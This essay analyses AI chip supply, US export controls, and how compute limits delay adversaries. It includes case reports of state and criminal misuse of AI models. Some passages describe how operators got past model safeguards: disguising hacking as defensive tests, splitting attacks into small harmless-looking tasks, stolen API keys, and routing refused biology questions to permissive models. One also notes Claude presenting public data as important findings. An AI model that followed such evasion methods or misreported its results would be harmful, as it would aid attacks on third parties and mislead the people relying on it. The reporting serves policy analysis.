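# AI chips, international competition and the speed at which adversaries gain advanced AI

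## What are AI chips, who supplies them, and who counts as an adversary?

An AI chip is a processor designed to perform the huge numbers of simultaneous multiplications and additions that artificial intelligence requires. Developers use these chips to build generative AI models, which produce text, code, images and other material on request, and to run those models for users. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips, including the H100 of 2022 and the newer Blackwell family. Frontier models, the most capable at a given date, take tens to hundreds of thousands of chips to develop, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a US research institute that tracks the world's AI hardware. An H100 cost about $34,000 on release, so most companies and many governments cannot afford to develop a frontier model.

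Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Two claims underlie that policy and much of the argument about it. The first is that a hostile state or group with fewer chips will acquire advanced AI later than it otherwise would. The second is that international competition speeds up that acquisition, because governments that fear falling behind spend more on AI and pursue it more urgently. Both can be true, but they are hard to reconcile in practice, because refusing chips to a rival is itself a competitive move and gives the rival a reason to build its own.

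### Who counts as an adversary

An adversary is a state or group that a particular government expects to act against it, so the United States and China can each apply the word to the other. US export rules restrict China "and other countries of concern", in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces them. BIS justified the restrictions in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official gazette, by saying that China wants advanced chips and supercomputers for AI models that will help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

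China's State Council also called AI "a new focus of international competition" in its July 2017 AI plan, which made protecting national security one of its aims and listed a lack of high-end chips among the reasons for China's lag (Hwang, 2018, *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*). China has since responded to the US restrictions with its own export controls on raw materials that chipmakers need, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

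The most important hardware question about an adversary is whether it trains advanced models or only runs them. China trains models at or near the frontier with a modest share of the world's compute (the computing power available to AI). Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which draws on customs records, estimates that since 2022 about 72% of compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the rest. Russia, Iran and North Korea, which Washington also regards as hostile, have far too little compute to train a frontier model and mostly rely on models that others have built.

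Criminal gangs and terrorist organisations have still less. They can use commercial AI services, download and alter open-weight models, whose parameters are available to anyone, or steal models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* names criminal enterprises and hostile states as likely users of stolen models, because both are hard to monitor and less constrained by legal penalties.

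### Inside the chip

An AI chip is usually a package of several pieces of silicon. The logic die does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside it, holding data and supplying it fast enough to keep the logic die working. Both rest on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that carries thousands of very short connections between them. Manufacturers cannot make a single logic die much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so the newest designs put several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell joins two large logic dies to eight stacks of memory, according to Epoch AI's study of Nvidia and its Chinese rival Huawei. Joining the pieces is a specialised process called advanced packaging, and a factory that lacks any one component cannot ship the chip.

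Even the best chip is far too slow to train a large model alone. To train a model, a computer works through vast amounts of data and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the output improves. An H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8-bit precision. A 2023 US executive order required developers to notify the government of any training run above 10²⁶ operations. One H100 running at full speed would take about 1,600 years to perform that many operations, and 20,000 would take about a month if none were ever idle.

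Chips that share a calculation spend time waiting for each other because they must keep exchanging results, and the more chips there are, the more time this communication takes. The cables and switches that connect the chips therefore matter nearly as much as the chips themselves, and even a large number of unconnected chips is of little use for training.

Running a finished model is called inference, and running a single copy takes much less compute than training the model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* estimates that one copy of a frontier model needed perhaps a few dozen chips in 2024. Altering a model with some further training also takes much less compute than the original run. Serving millions of people takes far more compute than running one copy. Amazon's cloud business has put inference at 90% of its machine-learning workload, and Nvidia has estimated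 80% to 90%. A spy agency that wants one capable model for its own analysts therefore needs only a roomful of machines, while a country that wants AI throughout its economy and armed forces needs data centres for inference as well as for training.

### Two units for counting compute

AI chips differ so much in computing power that simply counting them is misleading. A common solution is to measure them in H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) calculates this by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion. Both figures are for "dense" arithmetic, which doesn't save time by skipping zeros.

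US export rules use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, that the chip can theoretically perform. The 2 is there because the industry counts each step as two operations. In practice, the score is the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Multiplying by bit length keeps the measure fair between chips, since halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed. The rules' main threshold is 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16. The H100 scores about 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

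Huawei's current flagship, the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 8,000, or 0.505 of an H100's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026. Of these, 1.07 million would be Ascend 950s, equivalent to 540,000 H100s, and 430,000 would be older 910Cs, which at about 0.79 each are equivalent to another 340,000. The total is 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's expected 5.9 million chips. Nvidia would therefore produce about four times as many chips as Huawei, with about 25 times the total computing power.

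Both units measure theoretical performance. They leave out memory, the links between chips, and software, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips perform worse in use than the conversion suggests because their software is less mature. These omissions can make a large difference. A newer Epoch AI index, which accounts for memory and communication, shows world capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) growing 4.6-fold in a year, while plain 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Counting chips in H100-equivalents therefore gives a fair first estimate of what their owner could train, but a rougher estimate of what the owner could run.

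### From the drawing board to the data centre

Nvidia's engineers spend a year or longer on a leading chip design such as Blackwell, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Nvidia, like most chip designers, owns no factory, so it sends the design files to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC prints the circuits onto wafers, which are 30-centimetre discs of extremely pure silicon. Its lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to draw features smaller than a virus. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it took decades to develop the technology.

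Epoch AI estimates that a finished chip ships about sixteen weeks after its logic dies are made. Around the halfway point, TSMC packages the dies with memory from SK Hynix or Samsung in South Korea, or from Micron in the United States. The chip then goes to a server maker, such as Dell or Supermicro, or to a cloud company that arranges its own assembly. Most Blackwell chips end up in racks of 72, for which You and colleagues collected price estimates between $2.6 million and $3.5 million. The rack needs a building with networking equipment, storage, cooling and a lot of electricity before anyone can train a model on it.

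Huawei's chips have a parallel supply chain in China. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is the main fabricator and works without EUV machines. The memory maker CXMT is expanding its output of HBM, a shortage of which currently limits Huawei's production. The table compares the two supply chains, with shares from Epoch AI.

| Step | Main suppliers outside China | Their hold on supply | Chinese counterpart |
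|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia (US), followed by Google, Amazon and AMD | Nvidia alone: over 66% of AI computing capacity in use in late 2025 | Huawei |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | All | None likely before 2030 |
| Fabrication of advanced logic | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90% | SMIC, with older equipment |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Nearly all | CXMT |
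| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Most leading AI chips | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian |

Server assembly is missing from the table because many firms can do it. A handful of companies in the United States and places friendly to it carry out the earlier steps, which gives Washington unusual leverage. But Washington cannot act alone for long, because Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean firms do work that no American firm can take over.

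Supply is tighter at some of these steps than at others. In 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Most advanced logic went into phones, personal computers and other products. A chip designer short of logic dies can therefore outbid phone makers for them, but has few other buyers to outbid for HBM. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) forecasts that the memory shortage will last through 2027. By the end of 2025 memory made up about two-thirds of an AI chip's component costs.

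### Why governments reach for hardware

Governments restricted computer exports long before the current wave of AI. US rules sorted countries into tiers for sales of high-performance computers, and in 2015 the Obama administration limited sales of advanced processors to Chinese research sites connected with the supercomputer Tianhe-2. In 2018 Hwang, then an affiliate of the MIT Media Lab, applied the same reasoning to machine learning. Researchers publish their methods openly, the software tools are free, and more people learn to use them every year, so states will struggle to control any of these. Chips, by contrast, come from a few companies with huge factories that can't be moved. Hwang concluded that computing power was "likely to be a focal point for national competition", but left open whether US restrictions or China's efforts to overcome them would succeed.

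*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* compares the inputs to AI models. It rates compute high on four properties: outsiders can detect it, owners can keep others from using it, regulators can measure it, and few firms supply it. It rates data, algorithms and talent high on none of these. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the examples behind them are solid enough. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, which is hard to hide from a power company. Anyone can copy a published algorithm for free, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Skilled people are hard to count, and a free society has limited means of stopping them from working where they like.

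Controlling and monitoring AI hardware also has gaps. An owner can hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and an inspector who finds it still does not know what its computers are doing. The 2022 US export controls exempted consumer chips, such as those in gaming machines, and these chips keep getting more powerful. Training would be harder to detect if developers could make it work well across many smaller sites.

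The largest gap is at the end of the process. Training may take tens of thousands of chips, but the resulting model is a file that is as easy to copy as an algorithm. Anyone who downloads or steals it skips the step that needs the most hardware.

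## What do adversaries do with generative AI, and how much hardware does that take?

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Josh Goldstein, Girish Sastry, Micah Musser and colleagues published *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. They expected governments and hired propagandists to use AI in influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion. One possible remedy they listed was to restrict access to AI hardware. Few organisations could build a good language model at the time, and a propagandist without chips was unlikely to be able to.

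The effect of restricting chips depends on where an adversary gets its model. It can use a hosted commercial model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, which runs on the provider's chips, or download an open-weight model and run it on its own. It can also steal a closed model's weights (the file that holds its parameters) or train a model itself. Of these options, only training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. Nearly all the operations that investigators have documented since 2023 used hosted or downloaded models.

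### Hosted models

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into computer networks, and it believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Their software divided each attack into small jobs that looked harmless on their own, and they told Claude that they worked for security firms doing defensive tests. Claude mapped the networks, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. The operators stepped in mainly to approve the next stage. In one sequence Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical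 work.

Some of Claude's results were passwords that didn't work or public information presented as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. Most of their other tools were standard open-source security software. Claude ran on chips that served Anthropic's customers, and a ban on shipping chips to China does not stop someone there from using such chips over the internet under a false identity.

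Other users of Claude were in places that could not train a comparable model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Staff of three Iranian propaganda bodies used Claude to plan campaigns. They got around a block on Iranian users with foreign phone numbers and software that disguised their location. A weapons cell in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude to research, write and review guidance software for a rocket. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but not all. The cell test-fired the rocket, apparently without success.

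Russian-speaking hackers, whom Anthropic links to the espionage group Midnight Blizzard, had AI agents test whether security products detected their malware and rewrite it until it went undetected. They targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In China, a single operator compiled files on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist and Falun Gong figures, work that once took teams of analysts.

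Some attackers avoid paying for computing by using stolen API keys, the secret codes that connect customers' programs to a hosted model and identify the account to bill. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others. A lone French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen keys. In the provider's records, such activity appears under the account of the key's rightful owner.

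Anthropic's competitors describe similar activity. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that attackers were working faster at reconnaissance, deception and malware development, and the May edition described AI use on an "industrial scale". OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One group, covered in OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), posed as Americans and wrote posts against American data centres. OpenAI needs those data centres, so it has an interest in publicising foreign involvement in the opposition to them.

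An adversary that uses a hosted model depends on a company that can refuse requests and close accounts, which is a real but limited weakness. In May 2026 Anthropic shut down a service that gave virologists in blocked countries, some of them associated with military institutions, covert access to Claude. The operator was back within days, and later changed the service so that biology questions Claude would reject went to more permissive models.

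### Downloaded models

A campaign against a Japanese politician shows that a chatbot's refusal may do little to hinder a well-staffed adversary. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2025 a user connected with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. Investigators then found the campaign's hashtag on several platforms, with memes that OpenAI's models did not appear to have generated.

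The user's other reports described 300 operators in one province and trials of two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, on local machines. OpenAI could not confirm the trials. The staff seem to have had far more trouble reaching an audience than finding a model. One unit counted over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of them drew more than 300 shares or comments.

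Beijing also relies on private firms, which German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes as part of the state's system of censorship, surveillance and propaganda. The best-documented is GoLaxy, which grew out of an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Brett Goldstein (not the Goldstein of the 2023 study) and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University found 399 pages of its internal documents, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). The documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that profiles individuals and writes messages tailored to them. The system reportedly uses DeepSeek (SC Media, *Chinese firm linked to AI propaganda campaign*).

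Goldstein and Benson wrote in an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that GoLaxy had already used its technology in Hong Kong and Taiwan and might be preparing to expand to the United States. GoLaxy replied that its products rely mainly on open-source data and involve no special collection on US officials, according to Militarnyi's *Researchers Uncover Chinese Company Using AI for Propaganda*. Defense One (2025) noted that nobody had publicly confirmed direct government control of the company. A firm may also exaggerate what its product can do in its own documents to win customers.

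More is known about the model behind CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites. Recorded Future, a US security company, thinks the network rewrites news articles with an altered version of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. Other people have modified Llama 3 8B so that it seldom refuses a request, and these "uncensored" versions are free to download. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counted at least 300 sites set up in 2025. John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the network with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The Washington Post and the US Treasury have reported that the GRU helped pay for the servers.

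The identification relies on details that CopyCop carelessly exposed. Its sites published articles that still contained stray model output, including a statement that the model's knowledge ended in January 2023. In an interview with French television, Dougan showed a script that called Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computers. The date only roughly matches Llama 3 8B, whose training data ended in March 2023, but models often get such dates wrong. Recorded Future suggests that removing a model's refusals can also make it worse at following instructions, which would explain why some of CopyCop's articles ended with a question about what to write.

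### How many chips a downloaded model needs

To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit in the memory attached to the processors. The minimum is easy to calculate:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model stored at 4 bits per parameter needs half a byte for each parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore takes about 35 GB, which fits on one H100 with its 80 GB of memory. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes about 1.4 TB, so it needs at least 18 H100s. Storing more bits per parameter preserves more of the model's accuracy but takes more memory.

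| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | H100s at 4 bits | H100s at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 4 GB | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 35 GB | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 336 GB | 5 | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | 18 | 35 |

These figures are minimums that cover only the model weights. CopyCop's suspected model would fit on an ordinary gaming graphics card. Even 18 H100s would have cost about $612,000 at the 2022 price, excluding servers and networking. That is a small sum for a government, and a large criminal group could afford it.

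Adapting a model takes more memory than running it, because the computer also has to store the corrections it is making to each parameter. A common rule of thumb for full retraining is 16 bytes per parameter, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 128 GB (two H100s) and a 70-billion-parameter model about 1.1 TB (14 H100s). In *QLoRA* (2023), Dettmers and colleagues used less memory by leaving the original weights unchanged in 4-bit form and training a small set of additional ones, which let them adapt a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48 GB chip. CopyCop may not have needed even that much, since volunteers had already posted altered versions of Llama online.

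### Stolen models

An adversary that stole a closed frontier model could remove its safeguards at leisure, and would need about as much hardware to run it as to run a downloaded model of the same size. A connection of one gigabit per second could carry a 1.4 TB model file in about three hours, which is why developers try to limit how much data can leave their systems.

No public case shows a hostile state running stolen frontier weights. Google (2026) reported in February that it had not observed direct attacks on frontier models by advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, patient hacking groups that often work for states. It had frequently seen private companies try to copy a model's abilities by querying it, a form of distillation. The closest recorded case to a theft is the March 2023 leak of Meta's first Llama model, when someone posted online the weights that Meta had been sharing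 with approved researchers.

Criminals have begun trying to steal access to AI models. In 2026, a Russian-speaking group that used to break into hotel booking systems attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. It tried more than a dozen ways of getting access to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed, according to Anthropic. The group did steal other companies' API keys. A stolen key works only until its owner cancels it, while stolen model weights would work indefinitely.

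### Models of an adversary's own

China's police and army can use domestic models, but Chinese security bodies have still made an effort to use Claude. One researcher, whom Anthropic links to Chinese research institutions including the army's Academy of Military Sciences, used it to write about 16 pieces of software for jamming radar and planning attacks on air defences. The software's default scenario eventually included 12 targets in Taiwan. The researcher also connected the software to a model on an internal network, where no foreign company could monitor it or switch it off.

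Anthropic found that the Chinese company Moonshot was secretly passing some customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as those of its own model, Kimi. One customer, probably connected with the Chinese army, had submitted surveillance footage of a person in Chengdu. Anthropic also found that DeepSeek did the same with requests from someone handling data for a Russian defence agency. These users were unknowingly using an American company's computing supply to do work for a rival country's security services. Anthropic competes with both companies and has campaigned for tighter chip controls, and outsiders cannot inspect the account data behind its findings.

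Military AI work can also take very few chips, because a model that has to run on a drone's own computer must be small. A team of Russian freelancers used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones, and rented a computer with graphics chips to train an image classifier on footage from the war in Ukraine. A small language model on board was meant to choose between attacking, observing and returning, and the design allowed it to select human targets without anyone's approval. Anthropic saw the team test the software in simulation and on circuit boards, but does not report any use in combat.

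Procurement notices show some of what the Chinese army buys. For *Silicon Twist* (2022), Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu of Georgetown University read 24 contracts that army units and state defence firms awarded in 2020. They could identify 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* (2025), which drew on procurement records and patents, concluded that the army had quickly adopted DeepSeek's models in early 2025. Dozens of chips would be enough to run such models but not to train them. However, secret purchases don't appear in public notices, and a tender shows what a unit wants, which may differ from what it uses.

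### Why volume brings hardware back

The figures so far are for a single copy of a model under light use. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the chip has to read through the weights for each new token. An H100 can read about 3,350 GB a second, so a model with 35 GB of weights can produce at most about 96 tokens a second in a single conversation. The chip can serve many conversations each time it reads the weights, so each conversation takes much less chip time.

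According to Anthropic, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run thousands of fake dating profiles, which sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks and deceived at least 25,000 people. This averages about two messages a second. If each message was 100 tokens long, the total was about 200 tokens a second, which a handful of H100s running a 70-billion-parameter model could probably have generated.

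Agents need much more memory than chat conversations, because they have to keep what they have read available. Besides its weights, a model has to hold data in memory for every token in its current task, called the key-value cache. For Llama 3 70B, this takes about 0.33 MB per token. A conversation of 10,000 tokens therefore needs 3.3 GB, and an 80 GB H100 holding 35 GB of weights has room for 13 such conversations at once. An agent that has read 100,000 tokens of code or stolen documents needs 33 GB, so the same chip has room for only one.

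By that count, a thousand such agents working simultaneously would need about a thousand H100s. Better design can reduce this a lot. DeepSeek's models compress their notes to about a fifth of the size per token, and a 70-billion-parameter model that did the same would need fewer than 200 chips. Larger models need more chips. A state that wants to read a whole population's messages, or keep agents attacking thousands of networks continuously, therefore needs a substantial stock of chips.

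### Would restricting hardware have stopped these operations?

A shortage of chips does not seem to have held back any of these influence operations. CopyCop ran on a few servers, and the Iranian propagandists used Anthropic's servers. Having an audience mattered more. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, mainly because some of the accounts posting them were more popular. Without its AI chips, CopyCop would have published fewer articles, but it would still have had the sympathetic influencers to whom it owes much of its reach.

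Some evidence does suggest that a shortage of chips limits Russian propaganda. At a meeting in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news, and called for training models "from the Russian perspective". Russia might have trained such a model for him if it had more chips. But he could have run a much larger open-weight model on a single H100, so CopyCop's clumsy articles may be due more to a small budget or limited skill than to a shortage of hardware in Russia.

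The cases are also a skewed sample because they include only what somebody caught. Anthropic has studied 832 accounts it banned over hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, but a company can study only the misuse it detects on its own service. An adversary running a model on its own machines leaves no record with any provider, so the published cases probably overstate the share of operations that use hosted models and miss many of those that depend most on the adversary's own hardware. Case reports also can't include operations that never began because someone lacked the chips, which is the outcome Goldstein and colleagues' remedy was supposed to achieve.

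Hardware limits could still affect propagandists indirectly, by slowing the developers whose models they download. The limits might delay a police unit waiting for DeepSeek's next model. They could not have kept Llama 3 from CopyCop, because Meta, an American company, can buy as many chips as it can afford and chose to publish the model's weights.

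## How does a shortage of chips slow a developer down?

A developer with few chips has to train a smaller model than its rivals, use less data or spend longer on the same job. Better algorithms partly make up for this by steadily reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. A shortage therefore tends to delay a developer rather than stop it. For a developer with a seventh of the leader's compute, a simple calculation gives a delay of about eight to thirteen months. This assumes the developer can use other people's discoveries as soon as anyone makes them, which is often untrue.

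### Compute and the quality of a model

A short formula gives the approximate compute for a training run, in operations:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token of text, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

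Training lowers the model's loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts the next token. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, a type of relationship called a scaling law. In their data, loss was proportional to compute^−0.05, so ten times the compute lowered it by about 11%. A developer with a seventh of the compute would have a loss about 10% higher.

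Kaplan's group advised using extra compute mainly to train larger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that training data should grow as fast as model size, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed a model four times its size trained with about the same compute.

These early papers no longer describe how developers build frontier models. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so developers now train them on much more data than Hoffmann's ratio suggests. According to Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), frontier models may exceed that ratio as much as a hundredfold. After pretraining, the initial learning from text, developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. This can greatly improve a model without changing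 its pretraining loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a new method gets the same result with half the operations, 10,000 chips can do the work that used to take 20,000. Most estimates count better training data as part of the gain, because it also reduces the compute a developer needs.

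In an early study of image recognition, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 model, fell 44-fold by 2019, halving every 16 months. Progress in language models appears to be faster. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI automation, cites an estimate that the compute needed halves every eight months.

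The current central estimate is a sixfold fall each year, from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability, and then related capability to training compute:

capability = s × ln(training compute) + b

Here s is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of s comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because Meta trained the models in each family by the same method at different sizes. The average s was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. A year of improvement in algorithms and data therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

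The margin of error is huge. Results from the three families range from no improvement to 50-fold a year, and the newest family alone gives about 20-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a personal best guess of tenfold a year, with a likely range of 2- to 50-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold a year and reports that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Sixfold better algorithms and five times the compute would together raise effective compute thirtyfold in a year.

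### From fewer chips to a later date

Suppose a leader reaches some capability today, and a rival has k times less compute. Each year the compute needed for that capability falls by a factor a, while the rival's own compute grows by a factor h. The rival gets there after t years, when (a × h)^t has reached k. Rearranging gives:

delay in years = ln(k) ÷ ln(a × h)

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, by the Epoch AI shares given earlier, so k = 7 is a reasonable example. With a = 6 and h = 3, the delay is ln(7) ÷ ln(18), or about 8 months (0.67 years). An h of 3 means the rival's compute triples every year, which is slightly faster than the 2.6-fold growth in world AI compute that Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports. If the rival's compute does not grow, h is 1 and the delay is about 13 months. The table shows how much the delay depends on a.

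| Yearly fall in compute needed (a) | Delay if the rival's compute triples each year | Delay if the rival's compute does not grow |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 13 months | 34 months |
| 3-fold | 11 months | 21 months |
| 6-fold | 8 months | 13 months |
| 10-fold | 7 months | 10 months |
| 50-fold | 5 months | 6 months |

Because of the logarithm, even a large cut in a rival's compute delays it only a little longer. Halving the rival's compute, so that k is 14, adds about three months to the 8-month delay. Stopping the growth of its compute adds five months at first and more later. If the leader keeps tripling its own compute, after a year it will have 21 times as much as the rival, and the rival will need about 20 months to match the models the leader builds then. A government trying to stay ahead would therefore gain more from limiting the growth of a rival's compute over several years than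 from a single cut.

The capability scale of Ho and colleagues gives a similar estimate. On that scale, a sevenfold difference in compute corresponds to 0.168 × ln(7), or 0.33 units. The frontier has been advancing by 0.55 units a year, which puts the rival about 7 months behind.

The formula assumes that both developers spend the same share of their compute on training, and that their chips work equally well. Above all, it assumes that better algorithms reach both at once. Leading companies keep many of their methods secret, so a rival may learn of each improvement late. If it learns of them d years late, the delay becomes:

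delay in years = (ln(k) + d × ln(a)) ÷ ln(a × h)

Six months of secrecy would lengthen the 8-month delay to about 12 months, and the 13-month delay to 19. A rival that made discoveries before the leader would have a negative *d* and a shorter delay. Unequal access to algorithms also makes *a* harder to measure. One widely used estimate assumed that all companies had equally good software at any moment, which Epoch AI calls clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could cut the estimated rate of algorithmic progress to as little as one-ninth.

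Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, helps the rival. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of BERT's ability with 3% of its training compute. A follower that can query the leader's model might therefore catch up faster than a = 6 implies. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a much higher rate for followers, which would cut the delay to between four and six months. A commenter objected that the result depends on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods. Followers can match such developers quickly, but would take longer to catch a leader that has good algorithms as well as more chips.

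### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

When DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, many people took its low training cost as proof that clever engineering could replace chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts training at 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China with slower links between chips. That comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s and performed comparably or worse.

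DeepSeek's total covers one successful run. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million chip-hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and the remaining training took 5,000. The technical report states that the total leaves out earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and assumes the chips were rented for two months, which costs much less than buying them. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, which would have cost about $70 million at the H100's release price.

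The reported hours are about what the training formula predicts, though some people doubted them. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Multiplying 6 by 37 billion parameters and by 14.8 trillion training tokens gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) separately estimated about 2.5 million chip-hours from standard scaling formulas, which is close to the reported figure.

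Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token, eleven times as many as DeepSeek's V3 uses, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. That accounts for nearly all of the elevenfold difference in training chip-hours. DeepSeek's gain was real, but companies with far more chips could use the same method. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

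### Who gains from efficiency

More efficient methods let more developers afford to train a model of a given ability, which *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls the access effect. They also let every developer, including the richest, get a better model from the compute it already has, which the paper calls the performance effect. Developers with the most compute therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, even as older capabilities spread.

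In the worked example, a sixfold improvement in algorithms gives both sides six times as much effective compute, so the leader still has seven times as much as its rival. The improvement does not help the rival build a better model than the leader's, but it does let the rival sooner build one that is good enough to break into a particular kind of network, and the leader's newer models do not delay this. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that governments should prepare defences for a time when dangerous capabilities are widely available. They also want the largest developers to test for such capabilities and share what they find.

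This argument is a reply to the claim that efficiency makes a large stock of chips worthless. It is less reassuring about adversaries, because many harmful uses need only a fixed level of AI ability, which greater efficiency lets a developer reach with fewer chips.

### What else a developer needs chips for

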